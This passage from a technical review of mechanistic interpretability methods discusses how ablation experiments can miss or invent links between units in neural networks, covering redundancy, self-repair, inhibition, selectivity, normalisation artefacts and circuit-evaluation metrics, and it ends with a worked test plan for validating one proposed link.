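| Plain sum: $A_1 + A_2$ | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this result for circuits built from AND, OR and adding gates. Corrupting parts of an intact run finds complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and restoring parts of a corrupted run does the reverse. Most circuit-discovery methods corrupt an intact run, so they tend to miss redundant links.

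A unit that seems unimportant in one experiment may therefore become important once another unit is removed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) guards against this with a stricter definition, under which removing any combination of the unimportant components should not change the output. In the redundant network, $A_1$ and $A_2$ cannot both be unimportant by this standard. There are too many combinations to test, so the method samples them at random.

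The choice of inputs also affects whether ablation reveals a dependence. Mueller imagines one unit that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a unit that predicts country names. On a narrow set of texts, the two might always fire together and hide each other's effects. On more varied texts, each would sometimes fire alone, and ablating it would then reveal its contribution.

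It is unclear how common full redundancy is. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thought that the effects of several causes would more often add up, making each cause detectable. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating one readable unit's output barely changed next-word predictions (by less than 0.001 nats). The paper attributes this to redundancy, since ablating whole blocks did more damage than the single effects would suggest. It recommends ablating a feature's direction, which removes the feature from every unit that carries it. Without such a larger ablation, a tiny effect could equally mean that the unit does nothing.

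Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports evidence that mostly supports Mueller's view, although it looks like redundancy. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Scar. When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from a simpler question about who the main character is, the models tended to answer "Simba". Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Across three small language models, replacing the whole group changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

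Two separate subsets of neurons can each be sufficient to change the answer without any redundancy. Suppose that the correct answer leads by 2 points and that each of four neurons can reduce the lead by 1.1. Any two of them will change the answer, but their effects add up, and each effect can be measured on its own. In Yavuz's models, the sum of the single effects, scaled down by about a fifth, fitted the results for larger subsets well. Separate sufficient subsets were also much more common where the original lead was small (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), as we would expect from the example, although Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data.

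### Backups and self-repair

A backup can be harder to find than a redundant unit, because it may not fire in the intact network. Let $A_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(S - A_1)$ and $B = A_1 + A_2$, with $A_2$ in a layer between $A_1$ and $B$. When $S$ and $A_1$ are both 1, $A_2$ is 0 and $B$ is 1. Ablating $A_1$ turns $A_2$ on, so $B$ stays at 1, and ablating $A_2$ alone changes nothing. If $A_1$ always fires when $S$ does, $A_2$ never fires, so it has no activating images to compare with those of other units.

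*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that scores from an intact model can be identical for a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit. It also gives an example from GPT-2 small, where the correct name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 points. Ablating the three main name-mover heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the main heads and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

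To find backup heads, the method ablates each candidate head with and without the main heads present, and looks for heads whose ablation has a larger effect when the main heads are missing. Such heads might simply matter more in any damaged network, so the researchers also tried removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. The backups then scored 0.40 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so they were responding to the loss of the main heads in particular.

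The phenomenon also occurs outside a single sentence template. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and could have taught the model to compensate for missing parts. Rushing and Nanda later measured this self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3.

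They found self-repair in models from several families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between words, sometimes exceeding the original effect. They argue that incomplete repair is less of a problem for circuit discovery than it might seem, because a few components matter far more than the rest and should still stand out after partial repair. Borderline components may be wrongly included or excluded.

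Some circuits may have no strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent whether something is alive. After removing the links in each model's circuit, the researchers reran their gradient-based discovery method and found no second circuit that could do the task to a meaningful degree. This is evidence against a compact backup, though the method could have missed one spread over many weak links.

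### Inhibition

Suppose $A$ is either 0 or 1 and $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A)$, so $B$ fires only when $A$ does not. If $A$ fires on 1,000 of 10,000 images, $B$ fires on the other 9,000. Ablating $A$ raises $B$ from 0 to 1 on the 1,000 images where $A$ fired. An overlap score would miss this link because the two neurons never fire on the same image. A dependence score that counts only drops in $B$'s activation, like the one in Granular Concept Circuits, would also miss it. The correlation of −1 would reveal the link here, but correlation would not reveal this kind of link between sparse features.

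In the dormant backup, $A_1$ likewise keeps $A_2$ off. Rushing and Nanda suggest that real heads may do something similar by writing a signal that their task is complete. As evidence, they added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium to that head's own input. The more they added, the less the head contributed to the correct answer.

Inhibition can also occur between units that fire on the same inputs. Rushing and Nanda describe "erasure", in which an early component adds 1 to the score of some word and also activates a later component that subtracts 0.7. Ablating the first component removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. An overlap score would probably link the two components, which is correct, but would not show that they push the output in opposite directions. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the neurons that did most to compensate for an ablated head were often erasing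 neurons. The strongest compensating neurons differed from prompt to prompt, and none was among the top ten on more than 16 per cent of the words tested, so averaging over a dataset would make most of these links look weak.

If the inhibition cancels the excitation completely, the overall dependence disappears. Let $D = A$ and $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(A - D)$. When $A$ is on, $D$ is on and $B$ is 0. Ablating $D$ raises $B$ to 1, but ablating $A$ turns $D$ off and leaves $B$ at 0. So $B$ depends on $D$ and $D$ depends on $A$, yet $B$ does not depend on $A$. In Mueller's version, a hiker ducks because of a boulder and survives because of ducking, but does not survive because of the boulder. A chain of correct links in a circuit graph therefore doesn't guarantee that the first unit affects the last.

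### Polysemantic units and the selectivity debate

Suppose a polysemantic upstream unit fires on 900 images of cats and 100 of cars, and a car detector fires only when both this unit and a wheel detector are on. If the car detector fires on all 100 car images and none of the cat images, ablating the upstream unit stops it from firing, even though it responds to only 10 per cent of the images that activate the upstream unit.

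These counts are the same as for $A_1$ in the conjunction, so we cannot tell from the scores alone whether the upstream unit has two meanings or one broad meaning. We would have to look at the other 900 images, and even then the answer may depend on the description. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ablated a unit in an image classifier and found that the classifier became much worse at recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The unit's top images showed trade signs on white backgrounds, a pattern that all three classes could plausibly contain, although they seem unrelated.

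That experiment was part of an earlier debate about whether a unit's apparent meaning predicts its importance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of images:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

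Morcos and colleagues then ablated each unit and measured how much the network's overall performance dropped. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the drop in performance was only 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network.

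Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They ablated a unit that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. A unit's selectivity predicted the largest loss in any single class well, but predicted the overall loss poorly. Picking the largest of 365 losses will exaggerate the damage somewhat, but chance is unlikely to explain cases like this one, where a unit that responds to beds affects places that contain them.

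The two findings are compatible. The same problem affects links, because a downstream unit may depend heavily on an upstream unit for a small class of images but hardly at all on average.

Later work moved away from testing single units in trained networks. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that reliance on single-unit ablation could explain the conflicting results, partly because units can be redundant. Such ablations also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training. They found that networks did not need selectivity and that it sometimes impaired them. This doesn't contradict the result for beds, because a network that has learned a bed detector may rely on it even if it could have learned to recognise bedrooms in another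 way.

### Units that provide general support

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that mattered for most classes and others that mattered for only a few or none. A unit that matters for most classes may carry widely useful information, or it may provide something the network needs regardless of the input.

Suppose that unit $C$ equals 1 for all 10,000 images and that $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + C - 1)$. Then $B = A$, and $C$ is in effect part of $B$'s learned offset. If an experimenter sets $C$ to zero, $B$ never fires, even though $C$ contains no information about the image. Replacing $C$ with its value from another image changes nothing, since that value is also 1.

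Yavuz found a group of neurons that behaves much like $C$. The language model Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, and Yavuz selected the 12 neurons with the largest effects under zero ablation. Zeroing all 12 together reduced the correct answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same group reduced the lead by 24 per cent. But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12.

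The neurons therefore seem to contain no information about any particular city. They might still respond to something all the questions share, such as the two-option format. To find out, one would have to compare their responses to these questions with their responses to other kinds of text.

A unit can also have a widespread effect through normalisation, which rescales the activations in a transformer before each layer reads them. Suppose there are two upstream units, $A$ and $G$, and $B$ reads only $A$, after both have been divided by their combined length:

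$$B = \frac{A}{\sqrt{A^2 + G^2}}.$$

When $A$ and $G$ are both on, $B$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Ablating $G$ raises $B$ to 1, even though $B$ has no weight from $G$. Every other unit that takes input from $A$ would change in the same way.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, across many layers, this kind of rescaling compensates for about 30 per cent of an ablated head's direct effect on average. They also examined the words on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects. Ablating the head increased the scale of what remained on all of these words when they replaced its output with zeros, on 99 per cent when they used means and on 91 per cent when they used values from other texts. Using natural replacement values therefore does not eliminate the problem.

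### The single-cell circuit map

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* lets us compare labels with measured dependence on a much larger scale. The model, Geneformer, is a transformer trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. Ablating its 4,065 features at layer 5 revealed 1,393,850 links, half of them to layer 6. The median feature had 284 links, but 72 features had more than 1,000, and the most connected had 2,138.

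An automatic procedure had labelled features by comparing their decoder directions with the model's representations of genes, then checking whether the closest genes belonged to a known biological pathway. Eight of the 20 most connected features had no label. We would expect about nine in a random 20, because 46.2 per cent of all 4,065 features had no label. These figures don't support the study's description of the result as striking or of the map as dominated by unlabelled hubs.

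The map does show that labels are a poor guide to how connected a feature is. An earlier version of the analysis traced only 30 well-labelled features, so it could not have found the eight unlabelled hubs. Requiring matching labels would lose even more. If features in the later layers were labelled at the same rate, and links formed regardless of labels, only 29 per cent of links would have a label at both ends. An unlabelled hub may represent biology that the databases don't cover, or it may provide general support like $C$ or $G$. The map cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the experiment used only zero ablation.

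The study's claim about redundancy comes from a second experiment, which ablated groups of three features with related labels. It compared the effect of removing all three with the sum of their separate effects:

$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}.$$

The average ratio was 0.59 for features from the same pathway, compared with 0.74 for pairs in earlier work. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 94.1 per cent were smaller than the sum, and only seven were larger. The study concludes that the features are redundant and that the model has no logic gates requiring several features at once.

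The small networks support the opposite conclusion. In the conjunction, ablating either unit lowers $B$ by 1 and ablating both also lowers it by 1, so the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects is $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. If three units must all be on, the ratio is 1/3. In the redundant network, ablating either unit alone has no effect but ablating both lowers $B$ by 1, so the joint effect is larger than the sum, as it was for GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups. We would therefore expect a ratio below 1 from the gates that the study rules out.

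The low ratio doesn't prove that such gates exist, because there are other explanations. Each group had one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. If the first feature feeds the second and the second feeds the third, removing any one of them breaks the chain, and the ratio is again 1/3. Features with opposite effects would also give a low ratio, since their effects cancel when the experimenter removes them together but not when the formula adds their absolute values. The features may well contain overlapping information, especially if later ones are partly copies of earlier ones, but the experiment provides almost no evidence that one can replace another.

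### Computation or artefact

When an ablation reveals strong dependence between two dissimilar units, one interpretation is that computation normally produces such pairs. A downstream unit that fired on exactly the same inputs as each of its upstream units would add nothing to them. The comma and number features in Pythia-70M are useful because they differ from the features they feed, and a similarity filter would remove the steps that produce this difference.

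The other response is that the ablation created the dependence by putting the network into a state that no input could produce. Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, then found that part of the repair was a side effect of normalisation. Similarly, the effect of Yavuz's capital-city neurons was large, repeatable and absent for random neurons, but it depended on setting them to a value far from their usual one.

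These explanations predict different effects from turning on an upstream unit. In the conjunction, $A_2$ fires on 300 images without $A_1$. Turning $A_1$ on for those images should make $B$ fire, but $B$ should stay off where $A_2$ is off. Turning on a unit that only shares an input with $B$ should not affect $B$. A redundant unit should turn $B$ on wherever both upstream units were off, and an inhibitory unit should turn $B$ off. For this reason, Mueller recommends activating units where they are normally silent as well as ablating them where they are active. The injected value should be one the unit naturally takes, or the experiment will have the same weakness as an ablation that uses an unnatural value.

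For a unit like $C$, the effect should disappear when the replacement value comes from another ordinary input, and for one like $G$, it should disappear when the experimenter holds the normalisation factors at their original values. If an effect remains after both changes and appears on the inputs that the proposed computation predicts, it is much less likely to be an artefact.

A real effect can also come partly from disrupting the original answer and partly from supplying a new one. In the Lion King experiment, Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with values from an unrelated question, which contained no information about Simba. This typically reduced the correct answer's lead by 85 to 92 per cent, depending on the model, while values from the matching question reduced it by 152 to 189 per cent, enough to reverse it. The ranges of uncertainty are wide, but disruption may account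 for roughly half of the effect.

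## Testing whether a proposed link is real

Most published tests of circuits ablate many units or links at once. The standard scores compare a network's performance $m$ on a task in four conditions: intact, $m(M)$; with everything outside the circuit ablated, $m(C)$; with only the circuit ablated, $m(M \setminus C)$; and with everything ablated, $m(\varnothing)$. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses two such scores:

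$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points in the intact network and by 1 point with everything ablated. If the lead is 4.6 with the circuit alone and 1.4 without it, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

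A circuit can score well on faithfulness but badly on completeness. If either of two upstream units is enough to turn on a downstream unit, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But the network works just as well without that circuit, so its completeness is also 1, the worst possible score.

### Right units, wrong links

Both scores describe the circuit as a whole, so a circuit with the right units but the wrong links can still pass. Suppose unit $A$ sends signals to $B$, $C$ and $D$, the task depends only on the signal to $B$, and an analyst mistakenly draws a link from $A$ to $C$ instead. Many tests keep all of a unit's outgoing signals if the circuit includes any link from it. These tests would preserve the signal from $A$ to $B$, so the circuit could pass even though it omits that link.

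*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this source-level evaluation and compares it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the links in the diagram. On its copying task, source-level evaluation raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Comparing circuits by their shared units can also mislead. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), circuits for different tasks shared far more attention heads and layers of neurons than links, so two circuits with mostly the same units may still be wired differently.

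Even edge-level tests may not identify a unique set of links. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a per cent for the other six. Every circuit also outperformed 100 random sets of the same number of links. Yet when the researchers repeated the search on new samples of equally common words, pairs of passing circuits from the same model shared on average only 38 to 80 per cent of their combined links, depending on the model.

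Outperforming random links is also a weak test. The circuits in the largest model kept about 2.8 per cent of its links. A random set of that size would contain any particular chain of three links only about once in 45,000 draws, so a circuit with a few working chains can easily do better, regardless of its other links.

*Circuit Condensation* reports how much individual links matter in models given extra training to concentrate a task in fewer links. On the task of predicting which of two people receives something, cutting the whole circuit reduced median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random links left it at 0.98. But only 15 per cent of the circuit's links mattered when cut alone. In five of the seven cases small enough to search exhaustively, a smaller subset of the links was also faithful.

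Testing a link from neuron $A$ to neuron $B$ requires path patching or another method that changes only the signal from $A$ to $B$. Removing $A$ altogether changes all of its outgoing signals at once, so the result is evidence about $A$ as a whole rather than about that link.

### Consistency and specificity

A set of units can be necessary for a task because every task needs it. To distinguish such units from those needed specifically for one task, Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five language models, using 1,000 examples per task, and measured the effects of ablation on 200 other examples. The circuit for one example contained the top-scoring 10 per cent of units, and a task's circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

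The table gives median reuse, mean necessity and the mean specificity gap. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's circuit instead of a random set of the same size and mix of unit types, divided by the original accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task by ablating its own circuit, minus the average lost by ablating another task's circuit.

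| | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole layers of neurons, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole layers of neurons, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The EAP-IG circuits of heads and layers pass the usual necessity test, since removing one hurts performance on its task, but removing another task's circuit hurts it almost as much. A faithful circuit is not necessarily specific to its task either. In *GKnow* (2026), a circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes was more faithful on a pronoun task than the circuit found for the pronoun task itself.

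The neuron circuits are much more specific, but they cover only about 4 per cent of what the attribution method selects for a typical example. The rest varies between examples, and some of it is probably noise in the attribution scores.

Li and Subramani got similar results with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, the one model they tested. On the two-person task, ablating the 256 features common to most examples left accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples. An analyst who kept only links that recur across the dataset could therefore end up with a circuit for the template and miss the features that pick out the name.

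The study tests no individual links. It treats a circuit as a set of units, which inherits whatever links the network has between them.

### Circular validation

The way an analyst chooses links can almost guarantee the result of a later test. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, the algorithm that produced the 75 copying circuits. ACDC deletes a link if replacing its signal barely changes the output, and keeps the link if the output changes more. Replacing all the remaining links on similar inputs is therefore very likely to damage the output.

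Selecting links by similarity affects human judges in the same way. The 33 people who rated the links in Granular Concept Circuits saw the same kind of pictures that the method had used to choose those links.

Measurement noise makes the problem worse. Suppose an experimenter ablates 1,000 upstream units that have no effect on a downstream unit, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest measured effect will typically be about 3.2, but the same unit's expected effect on new inputs is zero.

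*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that a drop in performance after ablating a head is not enough to support a causal claim. The experimenter also needs to check that the code removes what it should, use a continuous measure that has room to fall, and compare the head with matched controls on data not used to select it. The second condition matters for null results because accuracy already at its floor can't fall further.

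### Tests that can contradict the selection

Testing a link on held-out inputs guards against noise but not against a flaw in the intervention itself. Yavuz's capital-city neurons had almost as large an effect on new questions as on the original ones, but only when he set them to zero. A held-out test is therefore stronger if it also replaces the neurons' activations with a different value from the one used to select the link.

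Researchers can also test a circuit on behaviour that its selection did not emphasise. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compared circuits with the full model on the answers that the model gets wrong. On the two-person task, four kinds of circuit preserved 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the model's correct choices under mean ablation, but reproduced only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors. Some of these circuits came from methods that try to match the model's whole output, including its mistakes. If a model is right 99 times in 100, failing to reproduce its errors barely changes an average score. One circuit for completing Python documentation did not show this gap, reproducing 69.4 per cent of errors and 65.6 per cent of correct answers.

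For single links, the most useful control is a random pair matched to the proposed one. Suppose $A$ has an average activation of 6 and an activation overlap of 0.4 with $B$. The experimenter could choose other upstream units with similar values, cut each one's path to $B$, and compare the drops in $B$'s activation. Matching for activation strength shows whether the effect comes just from removing a large signal. Matching for overlap shows whether $B$ depends on $A$ more than on other units that look equally related. If $A$ has a larger effect than all 100 controls, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 101. But some controls may have real links to $B$ themselves, so a few may have larger effects than $A$ even if $A$'s link is real.

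If cutting the path from $A$ to $B$ has no effect, the experimenter should cut it together with the paths from suspected substitutes, because redundancy can hide a real link. The experimenter should identify these substitutes separately, for example by measuring which units become more active when $A$ is missing. Trying thousands of combinations until one damages $B$ would bring back the selection problem.

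The test that depends least on the original selection is to predict which inputs the link will matter for. An analyst who thinks $A$ passes information about wheels to $B$ can predict that cutting the path will have an effect for cars seen from the side but not from above. A large average effect or similar top images would not guarantee that pattern.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) applied this standard to explanations of whole language models. The researchers found unexpected behaviours, edited the prompts to see what changed those behaviours, and had AI agents predict the results. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. This shows that information about a model's internals can seem explanatory without improving predictions, though it doesn't test individual links.

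### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests together what units are claimed to mean and how they are claimed to be connected. The analyst states which inputs should be interchangeable for each unit, swaps activations between those inputs, and measures whether the model's behaviour stays the same. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a unit that detects whether a number is even, whose activation on one even number should work equally well for another. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the method and, in *Causal Scrubbing*, applied it to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether brackets balance.

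*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the procedure as an intervention on every connection in the network. The experimenter replaces the values on connections outside the proposed circuit with values from random inputs, and replaces those inside it with values from inputs that agree with the original input on whatever the receiving part is supposed to compute.

One hypothesis might be that a car detector fires when one upstream unit detects a wheel and another detects a window. To test this on a photograph of a parked car, the experimenter takes the wheel unit's value from a second photograph with a wheel, the window unit's value from a third photograph with a window, and all other inputs to the car detector from random photographs. If the hypothesis is right, the car detector should respond much as it did to the original photograph. If the hypothesis also explains how the wheel unit works,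 the experimenter repeats the procedure on that unit's inputs.

The test can fail for two reasons. If the car detector also takes input from a bodywork unit, the random photographs will remove that signal, so the diagram is missing a link. If the wheel unit has a value of 6 for car wheels but only 2 for bicycle wheels, a swap from a bicycle will weaken the car detector's response, so the link is real but "wheel" is too broad a description. The overall score doesn't distinguish these failures, but running the two kinds of swap separately would.

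Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because an analyst can make any hypothesis more likely to pass by treating fewer inputs as equivalent. In the extreme case, each photograph is equivalent only to itself, so nothing inside the circuit changes. Adding a useless link to the diagram does not lower the score either, because the test then preserves more information. The analyst therefore also needs to try swaps that should change the result, such as replacing a wheel with no wheel, and to cut each link separately.

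*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks three formal tests by strictness, with causal scrubbing the most permissive and full causal abstraction the strictest. The middle test checks whether the network and the explanation match one step after the intervention. For a link between adjacent layers, this means comparing them at the downstream unit.

Compute is another limit, since a complete test needs part of a forward pass for every path through the proposed circuit. Testing one pair of units takes little compute.

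### Descriptions and neuron communities

A description of a neuron can be wrong about which inputs activate it or how it affects the model's behaviour, so it needs both an observational test and an intervention test. In 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues found both kinds of error in automatically generated descriptions (cited in Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*). Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found that input and output descriptions often differ, which helps explain why a description that passes one test may fail the other.

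Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons first and described them afterwards. For each of about 10 million prompts, they scored every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B by its activation times the gradient of the predicted word's log-probability, and selected the top five in each layer. They connected two neurons if both were selected for the same prompts far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into communities.

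These connections have no direction and don't measure whether one neuron affects another, so they aren't links in a circuit. They resemble activation overlap, but use each neuron's importance to the output instead of its activation.

The team tested communities of up to 128 neurons on new prompts, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A community had to meet three conditions to pass on a prompt. Removing it had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Keeping it while removing almost all the other neurons in the tested layers had to cause a divergence of no more than 0.2. Removing almost all the neurons in those layers, including the community, had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7. At least one community passed on 10.3 per cent of prompts. In a smaller experiment with a matched control, the figure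 was 9.9 per cent for real communities and 2.9 per cent for communities whose neurons had been shuffled within each layer.

A language model then labelled a large set of the communities. For each community, it read up to 100 prompts on which the community had passed, with the predictions before and after the community was removed, and chose from a list of functions that the researchers had written. The labels therefore draw on interventions, but nobody tested most of them on prompts chosen without regard to whether the community had passed. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

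One test examined a six-neuron community that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen whether or not the community had passed on them, removing the six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only those six and four generally active neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

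The team also tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed, with nearly all the other neurons in those layers removed:

| Community neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
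| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron produces most of the effect when it is alone, but the other five can replace it, so ablating one neuron at a time would make all six look unimportant. By contrast, in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one of the seven neurons raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The subsets show which neurons matter to the output, but little about the links between them. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 work without the layer 14 neuron, so some of their effect must bypass it. The layer 5 neuron may also act through the layer 14 neuron when both are present. To test this, an experimenter would have to change only the signal between them and record the layer 14 neuron's activation.

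### A test plan for one pair

Suppose an analyst has used 1,000 street photographs to propose a link from a wheel detector $A$ to a car detector $B$. Before collecting more data, the analyst writes down the claim that $A$ raises $B$ when a wheel is visible, most strongly when something hides the bodywork and not at all for cars seen from above. The analyst then tests this claim on 500 new photographs of cars.

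1. Replace the signal that $B$ receives from $A$ with $A$'s value from a similar photograph without a wheel. Leave $A$'s other outgoing signals alone, and record the change in $B$.
2. Do the same for 100 other upstream units with similar activation strength and similar overlap with $B$.
3. Replace $A$'s signal with its value from another car's wheel, then with its value from a bicycle wheel.
4. Compare the effects of step 1 on the different views with the written predictions.
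5. If step 1 has little effect, cut the paths from suspected substitutes, first alone and then together with $A$'s path.

Suppose $B$ averages 8 on the new photographs, and cutting the path lowers it by 3.0, while the largest drop for any control is 0.9. Using another car's wheel lowers $B$ by 0.2, but using a bicycle wheel lowers it by 2.6. Cutting the path lowers $B$ by 5 when something hides the bodywork and has no effect for cars seen from above. The link is very likely real, and it carries information about car wheels rather than wheels in general.

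Other results would point to different conclusions:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The drop exceeds the controls, both wheel swaps are harmless, and the predictions hold | A real link with roughly the proposed meaning |
| The drop exceeds the controls, but even another car's wheel lowers $B$ | A real link that carries something else, perhaps the wheel's size or position |
| The drop is no larger than for most controls | No evidence that $A$ is special; $B$ may depend slightly on many units |
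| $B$ falls when $A$'s signal is zero, but not with a value from a photograph without a wheel | General support or an artefact of zero ablation, rather than information about wheels |
| Cutting $A$ or a substitute alone does nothing, but cutting both lowers $B$ | A redundant link |
| No cut involving $A$ adds to the effect of the other cuts | No detectable link on these photographs; the similarity may come from shared input |
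| The effect appears only in the original 1,000 photographs | Selection noise, or a link that depends on something peculiar to those photographs |

If the bicycle result leads the analyst to change the claim from "wheel" to "car wheel", the same 500 photographs are no longer an independent test of it. The analyst needs new photographs and a new prediction, for example that van wheels should work as well as car wheels, but pram wheels should not.
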